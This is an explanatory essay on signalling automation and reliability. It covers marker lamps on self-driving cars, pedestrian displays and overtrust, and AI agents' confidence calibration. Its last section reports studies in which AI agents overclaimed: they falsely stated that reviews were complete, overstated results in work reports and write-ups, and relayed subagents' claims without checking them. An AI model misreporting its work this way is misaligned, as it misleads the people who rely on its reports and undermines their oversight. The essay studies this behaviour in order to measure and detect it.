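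The mark let drivers apply what they had learned from earlier automated cars to the next one, rather than simply inviting them to push in. A status signal can therefore tell people some of what a track record would, but only to the extent that the cars carrying it behave alike. Drivers who had met both defensive and aggressive automated cars accepted an average gap of 6.32 seconds in front of a recognisable automated car, close to the figure for defensive cars. Some of the cars they pulled out in front of were aggressive, and the mark did not show which ones.

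On public roads, labelling cars as self-driving has so far made little difference to how dangerously people behave around them. In 2019, Jenness and colleagues, working for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, drove a Cadillac around a fixed route on Maryland's motorways. On some trips it carried "self-driving" signs and another sign showing the automation as on or off. On others it looked like an ordinary car. The car had only driver assistance, and its driver watched the road throughout. A researcher in the back seat noted how passing drivers reacted, while cameras and radar recorded the traffic.

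The signs attracted attention. Passing drivers stared for longer, looked surprised, waved and took photographs. They also took longer to pass, which might be a hazard if they were looking at the Cadillac instead of the road, and they were more likely to move a lane further away. But they did not cut in or tailgate significantly more often than when the car was unmarked. Drivers behind it tailgated less when the sign showed that the automation was on than when the sign showed that it was off.

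The Maryland study is the closest thing to a test of the Chinese claim, and it doesn't support it. But the researchers could have missed a modest increase in cutting in, particularly if close cut-ins were rare. Hardly anyone in Maryland had met a self-driving car in 2019, so few drivers could have known how one would react if they pulled in front of it. By July 2026, Chinese drivers had been meeting cars with blue lights for up to four years. The Dutch experiment provides slight evidence that drivers learn from such encounters. Participants who had slowed down behind the automated-looking car before overtaking it cut in more closely each time they met it.

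Two simulator studies also found little effect. In one, by Fuest and colleagues, people drove on a motorway behind an automated car that sometimes had a cyan strip in its rear window. The car irritated them by keeping to 60 km/h past the end of some roadworks and by letting one vehicle after another merge in front of it in a traffic jam. The strip didn't change how they rated the car, how closely they followed it or how soon they overtook it. In a British study set in a virtual copy of Greenwich, described by Automotive Testing Technology International, most motorists chose gaps as they normally would even when they could recognise the automated vehicles.

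The motorway study does not contradict the Dutch one, because its participants drove behind the automated car, where the Dutch drivers had not changed their behaviour either. Fuest and colleagues suggest that the car's driving may have shown that it was automated even without the strip. If so, leaving off the lamp will not protect a cautious car for long, because regular commuters will learn to recognise it by the large gaps it leaves.

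The experiments make the complaint about cutting in plausible, but they don't show that it happens often or causes crashes. They also suggest that the developers who want to keep their cars unmarked should worry less about the marking and more about how the cars drive. In the Dutch simulator, people took advantage of marked cars that gave way and were wary of marked cars that didn't.

The same thing would probably happen to the refund agent. If it approves any claim after the third angry message, a notice that software is answering will help dishonest customers recognise the system they have read about online. Hiding the notice would only slow them down, because they could still send three angry messages to whoever answers. The shop would do better to stop the agent from giving in to angry messages, and then the notice would do the shop little harm.

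### The rules now in draft

One of the two sets of rules under discussion is a United Nations regulation, which would matter most in Europe and Japan. TF AVSR's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025) is a draft from the UN task force on the subject. At a session on the draft in October 2025, experts from France and Japan supported lamps that are visible from every direction and meant for pedestrians and other road users as well as the police. Japan's expert wanted the regulation ready by mid-2026.

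The drafts have since become less demanding. The June 2026 technical specifications from GTB, an international group of vehicle-lighting experts, would have made front and rear lamps compulsory on automated vehicles (*ADS marker lamps*, 2026). By September, GTB had a draft regulation that sets requirements only for vehicles that have the lamps and tentatively allows authorities to prohibit the lamps. GTB still had not settled which vehicles to cover or whether to allow lamps on the roof.

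Several of the proposed requirements would prevent the problems that China had. The June specifications cap the front lamps at 300 candela by day and 125 by night, and the rear lamps at less. A separate proposal, UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), would let manufacturers combine the lamp with a turn signal only if the blue-green light goes out on the side where the signal is flashing. It would also forbid the marker lamp to flash, so the lamp could not show what the car will do next. Most importantly, the June specifications require the lamp to come on automatically, and only in fully automated mode. They forbid a manual switch, so a driver could not turn the lamp on to impress people or to make napping look legal.

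In the United States, NHTSA announced its own proposal to change the federal standard for vehicle lighting on 23 October 2026, in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 108 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*. A car could have four to eight cyan lamps, with one or two each on the front, rear, left and right, at least 15 inches above the ground. They would shine steadily, and only while nobody in the car is expected to monitor the road. NHTSA wants a common standard because a mix of different lights could confuse other drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026). The public can comment for 30 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and final rules often take several months or more after that.

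The American lamps would be optional. A lit lamp would show that a car was driving itself, but an unlit car might have a human driver or belong to a robotaxi company that had decided against lamps. A cyclist deciding whether to try to catch the driver's eye would still have to look for a driver. Britain's voluntary P-plates have the same weakness. It would matter less if nearly every manufacturer fitted the lamps, but the companies that fear exploitation have a reason not to.

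NHTSA's condition for lighting the lamp would work well for AI agents too. Many businesses have an employee check the letters their software drafts, while others let the software send them unchecked. If a shop labels both kinds "produced with AI", its customers can't tell which were checked, just as Smith's police officer can't tell from the lamp which cars need an attentive driver. The shop could instead have its system automatically add a notice whenever no employee has reviewed a decision. The customer with the boots still wouldn't know how often the agent is wrong, but she would know that no employee had yet checked its decision in her case.

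## Do displays on automated vehicles help the people around them?

A marker lamp shows that a computer is driving, but a pedestrian wants to know whether the car will stop for her. *External displays*, which researchers call external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), are lights, text or symbols on the outside of an automated vehicle. Most of them show what the car is about to do. They don't indicate how well it drives, so they are not competence signals. But researchers have tested them extensively on people who must react to a machine they didn't choose, and a few experiments show what those people do when the signal is wrong.

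### What the displays try to replace

Designers want displays to replace a human driver's eye contact and gestures. Pedestrians mostly go by a car's speed and distance and by signs that it is slowing, so losing the driver's signals may matter less than it seems. In early trials where researchers hid the driver so that the car looked empty, pedestrians used these cues in much the same way. Movement is also hard to fake, because a braking car is already doing what a light would only announce.

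A car's movement is least helpful to a pedestrian when the car has just begun to slow. For a second or two, she can't tell whether it is stopping for her or for a junction further on. If displays are useful at any point, they should be useful then.

*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) analysed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025. The most common designs were light bars and other lights (163 publications), followed by screens with text or symbols (153), human features such as eyes and faces (47), sounds (44) and images projected onto the road (37). Industry concepts include a car that smiles at pedestrians and a laser that spells out "Stop!" to them. Text is clearer than a light bar to people who can read it, but a light bar works in any language once people have learned what it means.

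### What the research agrees on

Tran, Dey and Tomitsch examined whether this research was converging, and it largely is on what a display should show. Earlier reviews favour simple messages about the vehicle's state or intention, such as "stopping", over instructions such as "walk". Participants in experiments sometimes prefer instructions, but several people may see an instruction at once, and it may be safe for only one of them to follow it.

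Researchers still disagree about whether automated vehicles need displays. Critics say that pedestrians can already learn what they need from how a vehicle moves, and that a street full of different light displays would distract them. Supporters reply that people want the displays, and that a display can replace eye contact and clarify movements that people would otherwise misread.

Tran and colleagues think it is more useful to ask when a display helps, whom it helps and what form it should take. They compare the dispute to an old one over audible signals at pedestrian crossings. Major American organisations of blind people once disagreed about whether those signals were necessary, and the debate later shifted to which junctions should have them. The comparison is less encouraging for displays than it looks, because audible signals give blind pedestrians information they can't see, whereas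 a light on a braking car mostly repeats what sighted pedestrians can already see.

The review counts 29 industry concepts for passenger cars but only ten deployments, and some of those hardly use displays. In China, Baidu's Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on the car's movement to communicate. In the United States, Waymo uses a dome on the roof of its cars. In 2020 the dome began showing identifiers that help passengers find their ride, and by 2023 it could also display warnings to others that a pedestrian was crossing or to cyclists that a door was about to open.

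Regulators have allowed even less. The review found only one law in force, in Singapore, that was written for automated vehicles and covers their external signals. It requires a distinctive light to show that a vehicle is in automated mode. Everywhere else, older rules on vehicle lighting limit the colours and positions of lamps. One United Nations regulation allows cars to project only white symbols onto the road, which would rule out the green pedestrian crossings used in several experiments. Most of the research concerns displays of intent, but the rules written for automated vehicles mainly provide for a status signal.

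Tran and colleagues see this narrowing as a kind of convergence on what is safe and practical. But cost, durability and decades-old lighting rules also affected which signals survived, so their survival doesn't show that they work best.

The evidence for displays also depends on the test setting. The review cites Rouchitsas and Alm's observation that virtual-reality studies tend to find clear benefits, while tests with physical prototypes or disguised cars give more mixed results. Only ten of the 620 publications studied vehicles in real deployment or on-road testing. Tran and colleagues decided against pooling the results into one estimate because the studies used the same names for too many different measures.

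### In virtual reality

In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) put 40 people aged 21 to 30 into virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in turn. The automated cars either had no display or had a cyan light band on all four sides that blinked when the car was giving way. Some streets were otherwise quiet, some had people standing about, and in others somebody crossed the participant's path. Every participant went through all 18 combinations of role, display and street.

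| Average result | Without display | With display | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 | 0.7 higher |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 | 0.7 higher |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 | 0.5 lower |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.05 seconds | 13.79 seconds | 0.2 lower |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.84 seconds | 20.24 seconds | 0.2 higher |

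The last column divides each difference by the typical spread of the results, which makes the rows comparable. The display had a large effect on how people felt but a small effect on what they did. Drivers saved 1.3 seconds at a junction where the traffic rules left three cars waiting for one another, a situation where a signal could readily help. Cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer, and the display made no significant difference to pedestrians' times.

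It is good that people felt safer, as long as they were in fact safer. In this experiment they were, because every car that lit its light strip stopped. The introductory text had also told participants that the strip would blink when the car intended to let them cross. The results therefore come from people who knew what the light meant and never saw it fail.

In a Chinese experiment, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024, *Not all explicit cues help communicate*) showed 61 people aged 18 to 27 videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h on a road without a crossing. The car braked to a halt in half of the videos and drove past in the other half. Participants pressed a key when they would have started to cross, while a camera tracked their eyes.

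The car had five versions. The first had a human driver and the second had an empty driver's seat. For the other three, the researchers added a text label identifying the car as automated, then a sensor on the roof, then a display in the grille, so the last version had all three features. When the car was stopping, the display showed a moving pedestrian symbol.

People waited about 8.6 seconds on average before crossing in front of a stopping car in the four versions without the display, and 7.5 seconds with it. The display accounted for only about 7% of the variation in waiting times. People also rated the car's message as clearer with the display, at 8.7 out of 9 compared with 7.1 to 7.5 without it. The label and the sensor attracted glances but did not change when people crossed, although more than 65% of participants said afterwards that the label was important to their decision.

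The car in these videos stopped after eight seconds. So without the display, people typically set off about half a second after it stopped, and with the display, about half a second before. They saved about a second by acting on the symbol before the car's movement had fully confirmed it, which is more efficient if the symbol is always right.

When the car was not going to stop, the display showed a flashing car icon instead. People found this clearer than no display, but it did not significantly change when they crossed. The share who crossed in front of the car rose slightly, though most people still waited for it to pass, as they did with every version.

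### With a real car

*Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) tested light signals on a car that drove itself. On a Canadian test track, the car approached an imaginary crossing at 40 km/h while a participant stood at least three metres from its lane. For safety, participants did not cross. They held out an arm while they would have been willing to cross, and bent it upwards when they would not.

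Among the 19 people who completed this part, the signals made no significant difference to willingness to cross while the car was approaching, whether or not it was going to stop. With or without lights, people stopped being willing to cross when the car was, on average, 31 to 34 metres away.

The signals did work when the car was standing still. Fourteen people faced a stationary car that was due to pull away after 20 seconds. Without a warning signal, they remained willing to cross for 18.8 seconds on average. When an amber or blinking light came on ten seconds before the car moved, they remained willing for only about 15 or 16 seconds. This fits the idea that a display matters most when the car's movement gives people no information, since a stationary car looks the same whether it will leave in five seconds or in a minute.

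Chen and colleagues then drove the car by hand along a campus road, with dark windows to hide the driver. They filmed 52 pedestrians who met it without signals and 114 who met it with them. In both groups, only 27% looked directly at the car. People crossing in a group usually relied on whoever was already in the road. Eight people answered questions after meeting the car with signals. Four of them remembered the lights, and none of those four knew what they meant.

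That helps to explain why displays do better in virtual reality than on real streets. A participant in a headset has only one car to watch, has often been told what the light means, and is there to look at it. A pedestrian on the way to a lecture has no reason to look for the light or learn what it means. Public education and a common standard might improve the results, but they could not make pedestrians look at the displays.

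A standard would at least have to define what each pattern means. In another of the Canadian tests, most participants took fast flashing as a warning not to cross, but in the experiment by Colley and colleagues, a blinking band meant the opposite. People may interpret blinking differently depending on its speed.

### When people stop checking the car

A display that people can rely on gives them less reason to watch the car. If the display then fails, they may walk in front of a car that isn't stopping. Only 14 of the 620 publications in the review dealt with malfunctions, misleading signals, overtrust or similar problems.

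The first experiment on this question, *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), asked 18 people to cross a virtual street 12 times. A green person on the car's grille meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would not. For half the participants, the display was wrong in the ninth trial. Some saw the green person on a car that kept going, while others saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped.

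All nine participants waited. Those who saw the green person must have noticed that the car was not slowing, which is reassuring. But those who saw the yellow hand stayed on the pavement even after the car had stopped, and said the hand was the reason. Average ratings of safety, trust and confidence dropped sharply in that trial and recovered in the next. At the end, seven of the nine said the car had behaved as they expected.

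Holländer and colleagues see the quick recovery of trust as a basis for overtrust, although nobody stepped out in front of a moving car. Their interpretation is reasonable, because people went back to trusting the display almost at once after it had been wrong in one of nine trials, which would be far too unreliable for a real street. But only four or five participants saw the dangerous error, and they had seen the green person work only about four times before.

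Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, gave people much longer to get used to the display. Sixty participants at the University of Leeds walked freely in a room with a street projected on its walls. A white light band pulsed around the car when it was giving way. By the end of the third block of trials, each participant had seen the light 18 times, and the car had slowed every time.

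In the next trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car carried on at 30 miles an hour, fast enough to reach the participant in just under three seconds. This time, 35% of participants walked onto the road.

Their result doesn't contradict the smaller study. Only four or five people saw the dangerous error there, and if each had a 35% chance of stepping out, there was a 12% to 18% chance that none of them would. The figure on a real street is probably lower than 35%, because people take risks in a simulator that they would not take in real traffic. The researchers left seven of the 60 participants out of the main analysis because those seven so often walked out in front of cars that showed no light and did not stop. Still, even a few per cent would be alarming for a device meant to make crossing safer.

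The timing of the light mattered less than the researchers expected. For half of the participants, the light had always come on one second before the car began to brake, and for the rest, one second after. The group with the early light crossed sooner in normal trials but was not significantly more likely to step out when the light failed. So delaying the light until the car is visibly braking may not be enough to keep people checking whether the car is braking.

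People who have had a good experience with an automated car can also trust it too much. Nine of the participants on the Canadian test track had ridden in the car beforehand. They were willing to cross when it was closer than the other participants would accept, with or without signals, and they misread its steady amber light. The light meant that the car would not stop, but they thought it meant that the car had detected them and would stop. The participants who had not taken the ride understood the warning and complied with it.

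Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching people what displays can and can't do, and Holländer and colleagues also want pedestrians to be trained. Training is more practical for users than for bystanders, because a carmaker can require the owner to watch a video but can't reach every child and tourist who might cross in front of the car.

Pedestrians can at least compare the light with the car's movement, but the customer with the boots often has nothing to compare with what the refund agent tells her. If it writes that her money is on its way, she isn't being careless by checking less, because she can't see whether it has made the payment and will find out that it hasn't only when the money fails to arrive.

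### When the message is for somebody else

A driver usually waves at one person and can see whether that person has reacted, but a light on the front of a car signals to everyone who can see it. Suppose a car is slowing for a pedestrian 20 metres further down the road. Its light correctly shows that it is giving way, but a second pedestrian nearer the car may think the light is for her. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that their failure trial could happen this way in real traffic, without any fault in the display.

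People can also misjudge how much of the road a message covers. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024) had 32 people cross a virtual street with one lane in each direction. An automated car always stopped in the near lane. In one condition, it then projected a green zebra crossing onto its own lane, regardless of traffic in the other lane. In another, the cars shared information, and the crossing stayed red until both lanes were safe. Other trials had no display.

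Participants set off about two seconds earlier with the green crossing than without a display. They felt safer with either kind of crossing, but they were not measurably safer. Vehicles hit them seven times without a display, ten times with the green crossing and twelve times with the shared system, all in the far lane. These differences were not statistically significant, so the displays may not have caused any of the extra collisions.

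Three of the collisions happened because participants thought the green crossing covered the whole street. Two of them described seeing the green and crossing the entire street. The third knew about the shared system from the briefing and assumed it was operating when it was not. Ten other collisions happened because participants expected vehicles, especially automated ones, to stop or slow down for them.

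The red crossing was meant to prevent such mistakes, but it created new ones. A display that tries to cover more of the situation also gives people more to misinterpret. Some people refused to cross at all, although the researchers had intended the red crossing only as a call for caution. Others saw the familiar stripes and a stationary car, and crossed despite the colour.

Messages about intent are therefore safest when they describe only the vehicle, as the reviews recommend. "Stopping" is true for everyone who reads it, while "cross now" may be true for one person and dangerous for another. Even so, a true message can mislead someone who doesn't know what prompted it. An AI agent can avoid this more easily than a car, because it can name the person it means, and a car can't address a stranger by name. If the refund agent tells the shoe supplier "your claim is approved" and copies in the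 customer, she may think her refund has gone through. The agent could prevent this by writing "the supplier's claim is approved" instead.

### Has anyone tested a display of reliability?

Nobody seems to have tested a display that shows bystanders how reliable an automated vehicle is. The messages listed in Tran and colleagues' review include intent, warnings, identification and the vehicle's state, but not its reliability. Researchers have proposed reliability and uncertainty displays for automated cars, but in a literature mainly about drivers and passengers.

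The closest work on external signals concerns automated cars that can't continue driving normally. *Promoting trust in HAVs of following manual drivers* (Hub, Hess and colleagues) examined how light signals and driving behaviour could inform the drivers behind a car during a "minimal risk maneuver", in which the car brings itself to a safer state, usually a stop. Such signals show that something has already gone wrong, while a reliability display would have to show beforehand how likely that was.

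The Dutch experiment with the fake self-driving Prius gave other drivers information about reliability in a written note rather than on a display. Only the favourable note changed how they drove. A display on the car might work differently because people would see it when deciding what to do, but there is no evidence either way.

A general reliability figure would be of little use to a pedestrian, who has perhaps three seconds and needs to know about this car at this crossing. Like the refund agent's constant 90%, the figure would be the same on a car that was about to fail.

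A more useful design might turn on the yielding light only when the car's software was very confident that it had detected a pedestrian and could stop in time. The light would then work as a crude confidence signal, and its absence would be a cue to rely on the car's movement. Engineers could test this in a simulator by making the light fail at different known rates and counting how many people still looked at the car. The count would matter because a light that failed less often might also lead more people to stop looking.

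## Can an AI agent tell how reliable it is?

A car that turns on its yielding light only when it is very confident needs a measure of its confidence, and so does an agent that writes a refund letter giving the chance that the decision is right. The simplest way to get this measure is to ask the agent. When researchers did so, agents usually predicted more success than they achieved, and were often about as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. The second problem is more serious, because a simple calculation can correct the first.

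### How to score a confidence signal

Suppose the refund agent decides ten claims. It states 90% confidence in five of its decisions and gets four of them right. It states 60% confidence in the other five and gets two right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration. It sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group:

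ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. The agent was right 80% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, a gap of 0.1, and 40% of the time when it stated 60%, a gap of 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. A perfectly calibrated agent scores 0.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It pairs every success with every failure and counts how often the success had the higher confidence. Ties get half credit, as in the formula in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026):

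AUROC = (pairs in which the success had higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Pairing each of the agent's six successes with each of its four failures gives 24 pairs. The success had the higher confidence in 12 pairs, and 10 were ties, which count as half each, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or 0.71. A perfect signal scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.5.

The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

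Brier = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (c − y)²

At 90% confidence, each of the four successes adds 0.01 and the one failure adds 0.81. At 60%, each of the two successes adds 0.16 and each of the three failures adds 0.36. The total is 2.25, and dividing by the ten predictions gives a score of 0.225. Lower scores are better, and an agent gets the best expected score by stating the true chance of success.

An agent that stated 60% confidence in all ten claims, and also got six right, would have a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than the first agent's.

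### What agents predicted about software tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software problems that typically require changes to several files and are graded by automated tests. A separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, then estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run the tests.

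The researchers asked for estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after the solution was finished. In one variant, they told the estimating agent to look for bugs in the finished solution before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted three-quarters through | Predicted afterwards | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
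| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates were also poor at distinguishing successful tasks from failed ones. For estimates made after the work was finished, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. These figures are imprecise because there were so few successes. GPT's true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.70, so the study can't rule out modest discrimination.

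All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information. The differences are not statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it wasn't sure that anyone could find the name of a required setting without outside documentation. An agent built on the same model gave 82% after seeing a tidy-looking solution, which failed.

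### Why doubts during the work meant little

Confidence usually fell as the work went on, in 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. The drop was a poor warning of failure, because confidence fell about as much on the tasks that the models went on to solve. Claude's fell slightly more on those, by 46 percentage points compared with 38 on the failures. Stopping an agent when its confidence dropped would have ended successful attempts as well as failed ones. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, but it solved only 22 tasks.

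In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer hard research questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, no measure they tried, including stated confidence, had an average AUROC above 0.60. When the agents had finished, stated confidence reached 0.85.

The agents often changed direction. On one set of questions, 87% of attempts included at least one change, and the average number of changes was more than eight. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% when a better search led to the right man. The early doubts were about searches that the agent later abandoned.

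The 0.85 is much better than any result in Kaddour's study, probably because a research agent can check its final answer against each clue in the question. Kaddour's agents couldn't run the tests that decided whether they had succeeded. The refund agent can check some facts, such as an order date, against the database, but the database doesn't show whether the customer's sole came off because of a defect or because she wore the boots up a mountain.

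Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. They asked ten models for a new confidence estimate after every action on a different set of software tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The difference may be because these agents were judging their own work in progress, while Kaddour's were judging somebody else's. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after the first step.

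### Looking for bugs and correcting the scale

Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points. Sometimes it found a real problem. One task was to make a new field appear in search results, and the agent's solution added the field in one place. In an ordinary review, the agent gave this solution, which turned out to fail, an 85% chance of working. When told to look for bugs, it noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out and put the chance at 25%.

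For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell further on failures than on successes, so the instruction may have improved discrimination, though the improvement was not statistically significant. GPT's confidence fell by nearly the same amount on both, 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. Its ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30 only because lower confidence is closer to the actual success rate when most tasks fail.

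A simple statistical correction called Platt scaling did far better. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve to past predictions and outcomes, then used it to correct each stated confidence. This cut GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01.

The ten refund claims show why rescaling doesn't help to find the failures. Suppose the shop notices that "90%" has meant 80% in practice and "60%" has meant 40%, and prints the corrected figures. The ECE falls from 0.15 to 0, but the AUROC is still 0.71 because the corrected figures rank the claims in the same order.

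GPT's confidence was nearly the same for successes and failures, so an accurate correction would move almost every estimate close to the average success rate of 35%. A programmer would learn from the corrected estimate that the agent usually fails at such tasks, but little about whether the solution in front of her is correct. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar result for an older model, GPT-4.1. Rescaling removed 44 percentage points of overconfidence but barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.64 before and 0.62 after, a difference well within chance.

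A correction also works only for the kind of task it was based on. If the shop based the correction on disputed claims and then applied it to simple returns, the agent would seem less reliable than it is.

### Why other tests show better calibration

Rabanser and colleagues had 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, rate their confidence after finishing each task. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other is the simulated customer service described earlier, with 26 airline tasks. Every model attempted every task five times.

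Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its actual success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even in customer service, discarding a model's least confident answers was usually no better than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

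In the repeated attempts, models often solved a task once and failed it another time with the same instructions. This limits how accurately any agent could predict the result of a single attempt, however well it assesses itself. If the refund agent would decide a claim correctly in three attempts out of five, the best prediction it can make beforehand is a 60% chance of success.

Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. It was among the best-calibrated models on GAIA, but 34 points too confident on Kaddour's software tasks. Task difficulty probably explains most of the difference. A model that tends to report about 65% confidence on any task will look well calibrated on tasks where it succeeds two-thirds of the time, and badly overconfident on tasks where it succeeds a quarter of the time.

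Errors in the benchmarks also make agents look overconfident. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident in a correct answer is marked wrong. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and when Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, calibration improved markedly. But such errors can hardly explain Kaddour's results. For Claude's estimates to have been right on average, the tests would have had to reject 34 correct solutions out of 100.

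### More recent models

The models Kaddour tested are now out of date. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, solves 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5's Benchmarks Are Self-Reported, Epoch AI's Evaluation Is Pending*. If it still predicted 61%, as Opus 4.5 did, it would underestimate its success rate.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models from mid-2026 on 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. The agents either received only the documents they needed or had to find them among many irrelevant ones.

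Given only the documents it needed, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right 83% of the time. A person could not have used its stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

Claude Fable 5 did much better. When it stated at least 90% confidence, its stated confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time. When the evidence was hard to find, it became slightly overconfident, but its stated confidence still helped to locate mistakes. It stated less than 90% in 37 of the 118 answers that came with a figure, so an analyst who rechecked only those 37 would have reviewed 14 of its 23 mistakes.

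These numbers depend on how strictly the answers are marked. Sánchez found that the grading program had rejected some correct answers because they were phrased differently from the key. Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong had been given with at least 80% confidence, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

The same model can be well calibrated on one task and not on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol almost perfectly calibrated when judging whether a portrait was AI-generated, with average confidence 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy. It would be a mistake for a shop to trust the model's confidence about refunds because of this result. Both models already have successors, whose calibration may differ.

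### When the agent reports that it has finished

Most people never ask an agent to state its confidence as a percentage. They take its report that the work is done as a sign of confidence.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on tasks that required reviewing every file in a folder, such as checking a billing service for security problems. The files fitted easily within each model's capacity. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 68% of runs.

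In those incomplete runs, 80% of the reports were misleading. About 53% stated that the review was complete, and 27% didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. Claude Fable 5, the better calibrated of Sánchez's two main examples, falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs.

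This failure is different from a poor estimate of success. An agent can't be certain that its solution will pass hidden tests, but its record shows which files it opened. A simple program could check the agent's report against that record without asking the agent for its opinion.

There is other evidence that agents overstate their success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 69% of 339 false or unsupported claims overstated success. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes two agents that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results.

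Admissions of failure may be more trustworthy than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A shop could reasonably act on "I could not verify the order date" while still checking some of the letters in which the agent expresses no doubt.

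Agents may be improving here too. Digital Applied (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. The contrast with Smyth's results suggests that honesty in one kind of report doesn't guarantee honesty in another.

### Doubts that disappear between steps

An agent's uncertainty at one step may not carry over to the next. Suppose the refund agent reads the purchase date from a blurred photograph of a receipt as probably 3 March, though it could be 8 March. If it passes on only "3 March", the next step will treat that guess as a fact when calculating the return window. The agent could then be very confident that the window has closed, because the arithmetic is easy.

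In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem and argue that passing on a confidence score isn't enough. For example, "3 March, 70%" signals that the next step should be careful, but omits the alternative, 8 March. Their system keeps the possible answers and the support for each, and revises them as new evidence arrives. In tests on four kinds of question with two small models, it separated right from wrong answers better than four earlier methods.

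The problem can also arise when one agent delegates work to another. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A confidence figure on the final letter may therefore apply only to the last step.

### What an agent can honestly report

If an agent is no more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, the most it can honestly report is its average success rate on that kind of task. Adjusting that figure for individual attempts would only add noise.

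In Kaddour's results, the agents would have had better (lower) Brier scores if they had stated their average success rate for every task. An agent that always states its true success rate p scores p × (1 − p). GPT would have scored 0.23 by always stating 35%, but its actual estimates after the work scored 0.40. Always stating 22% would have given Gemini 0.17 instead of 0.65, and always stating 27% would have given Claude 0.20 instead of 0.36. Looking for bugs and combining several estimates both improved the scores, but neither did better than always stating the average.

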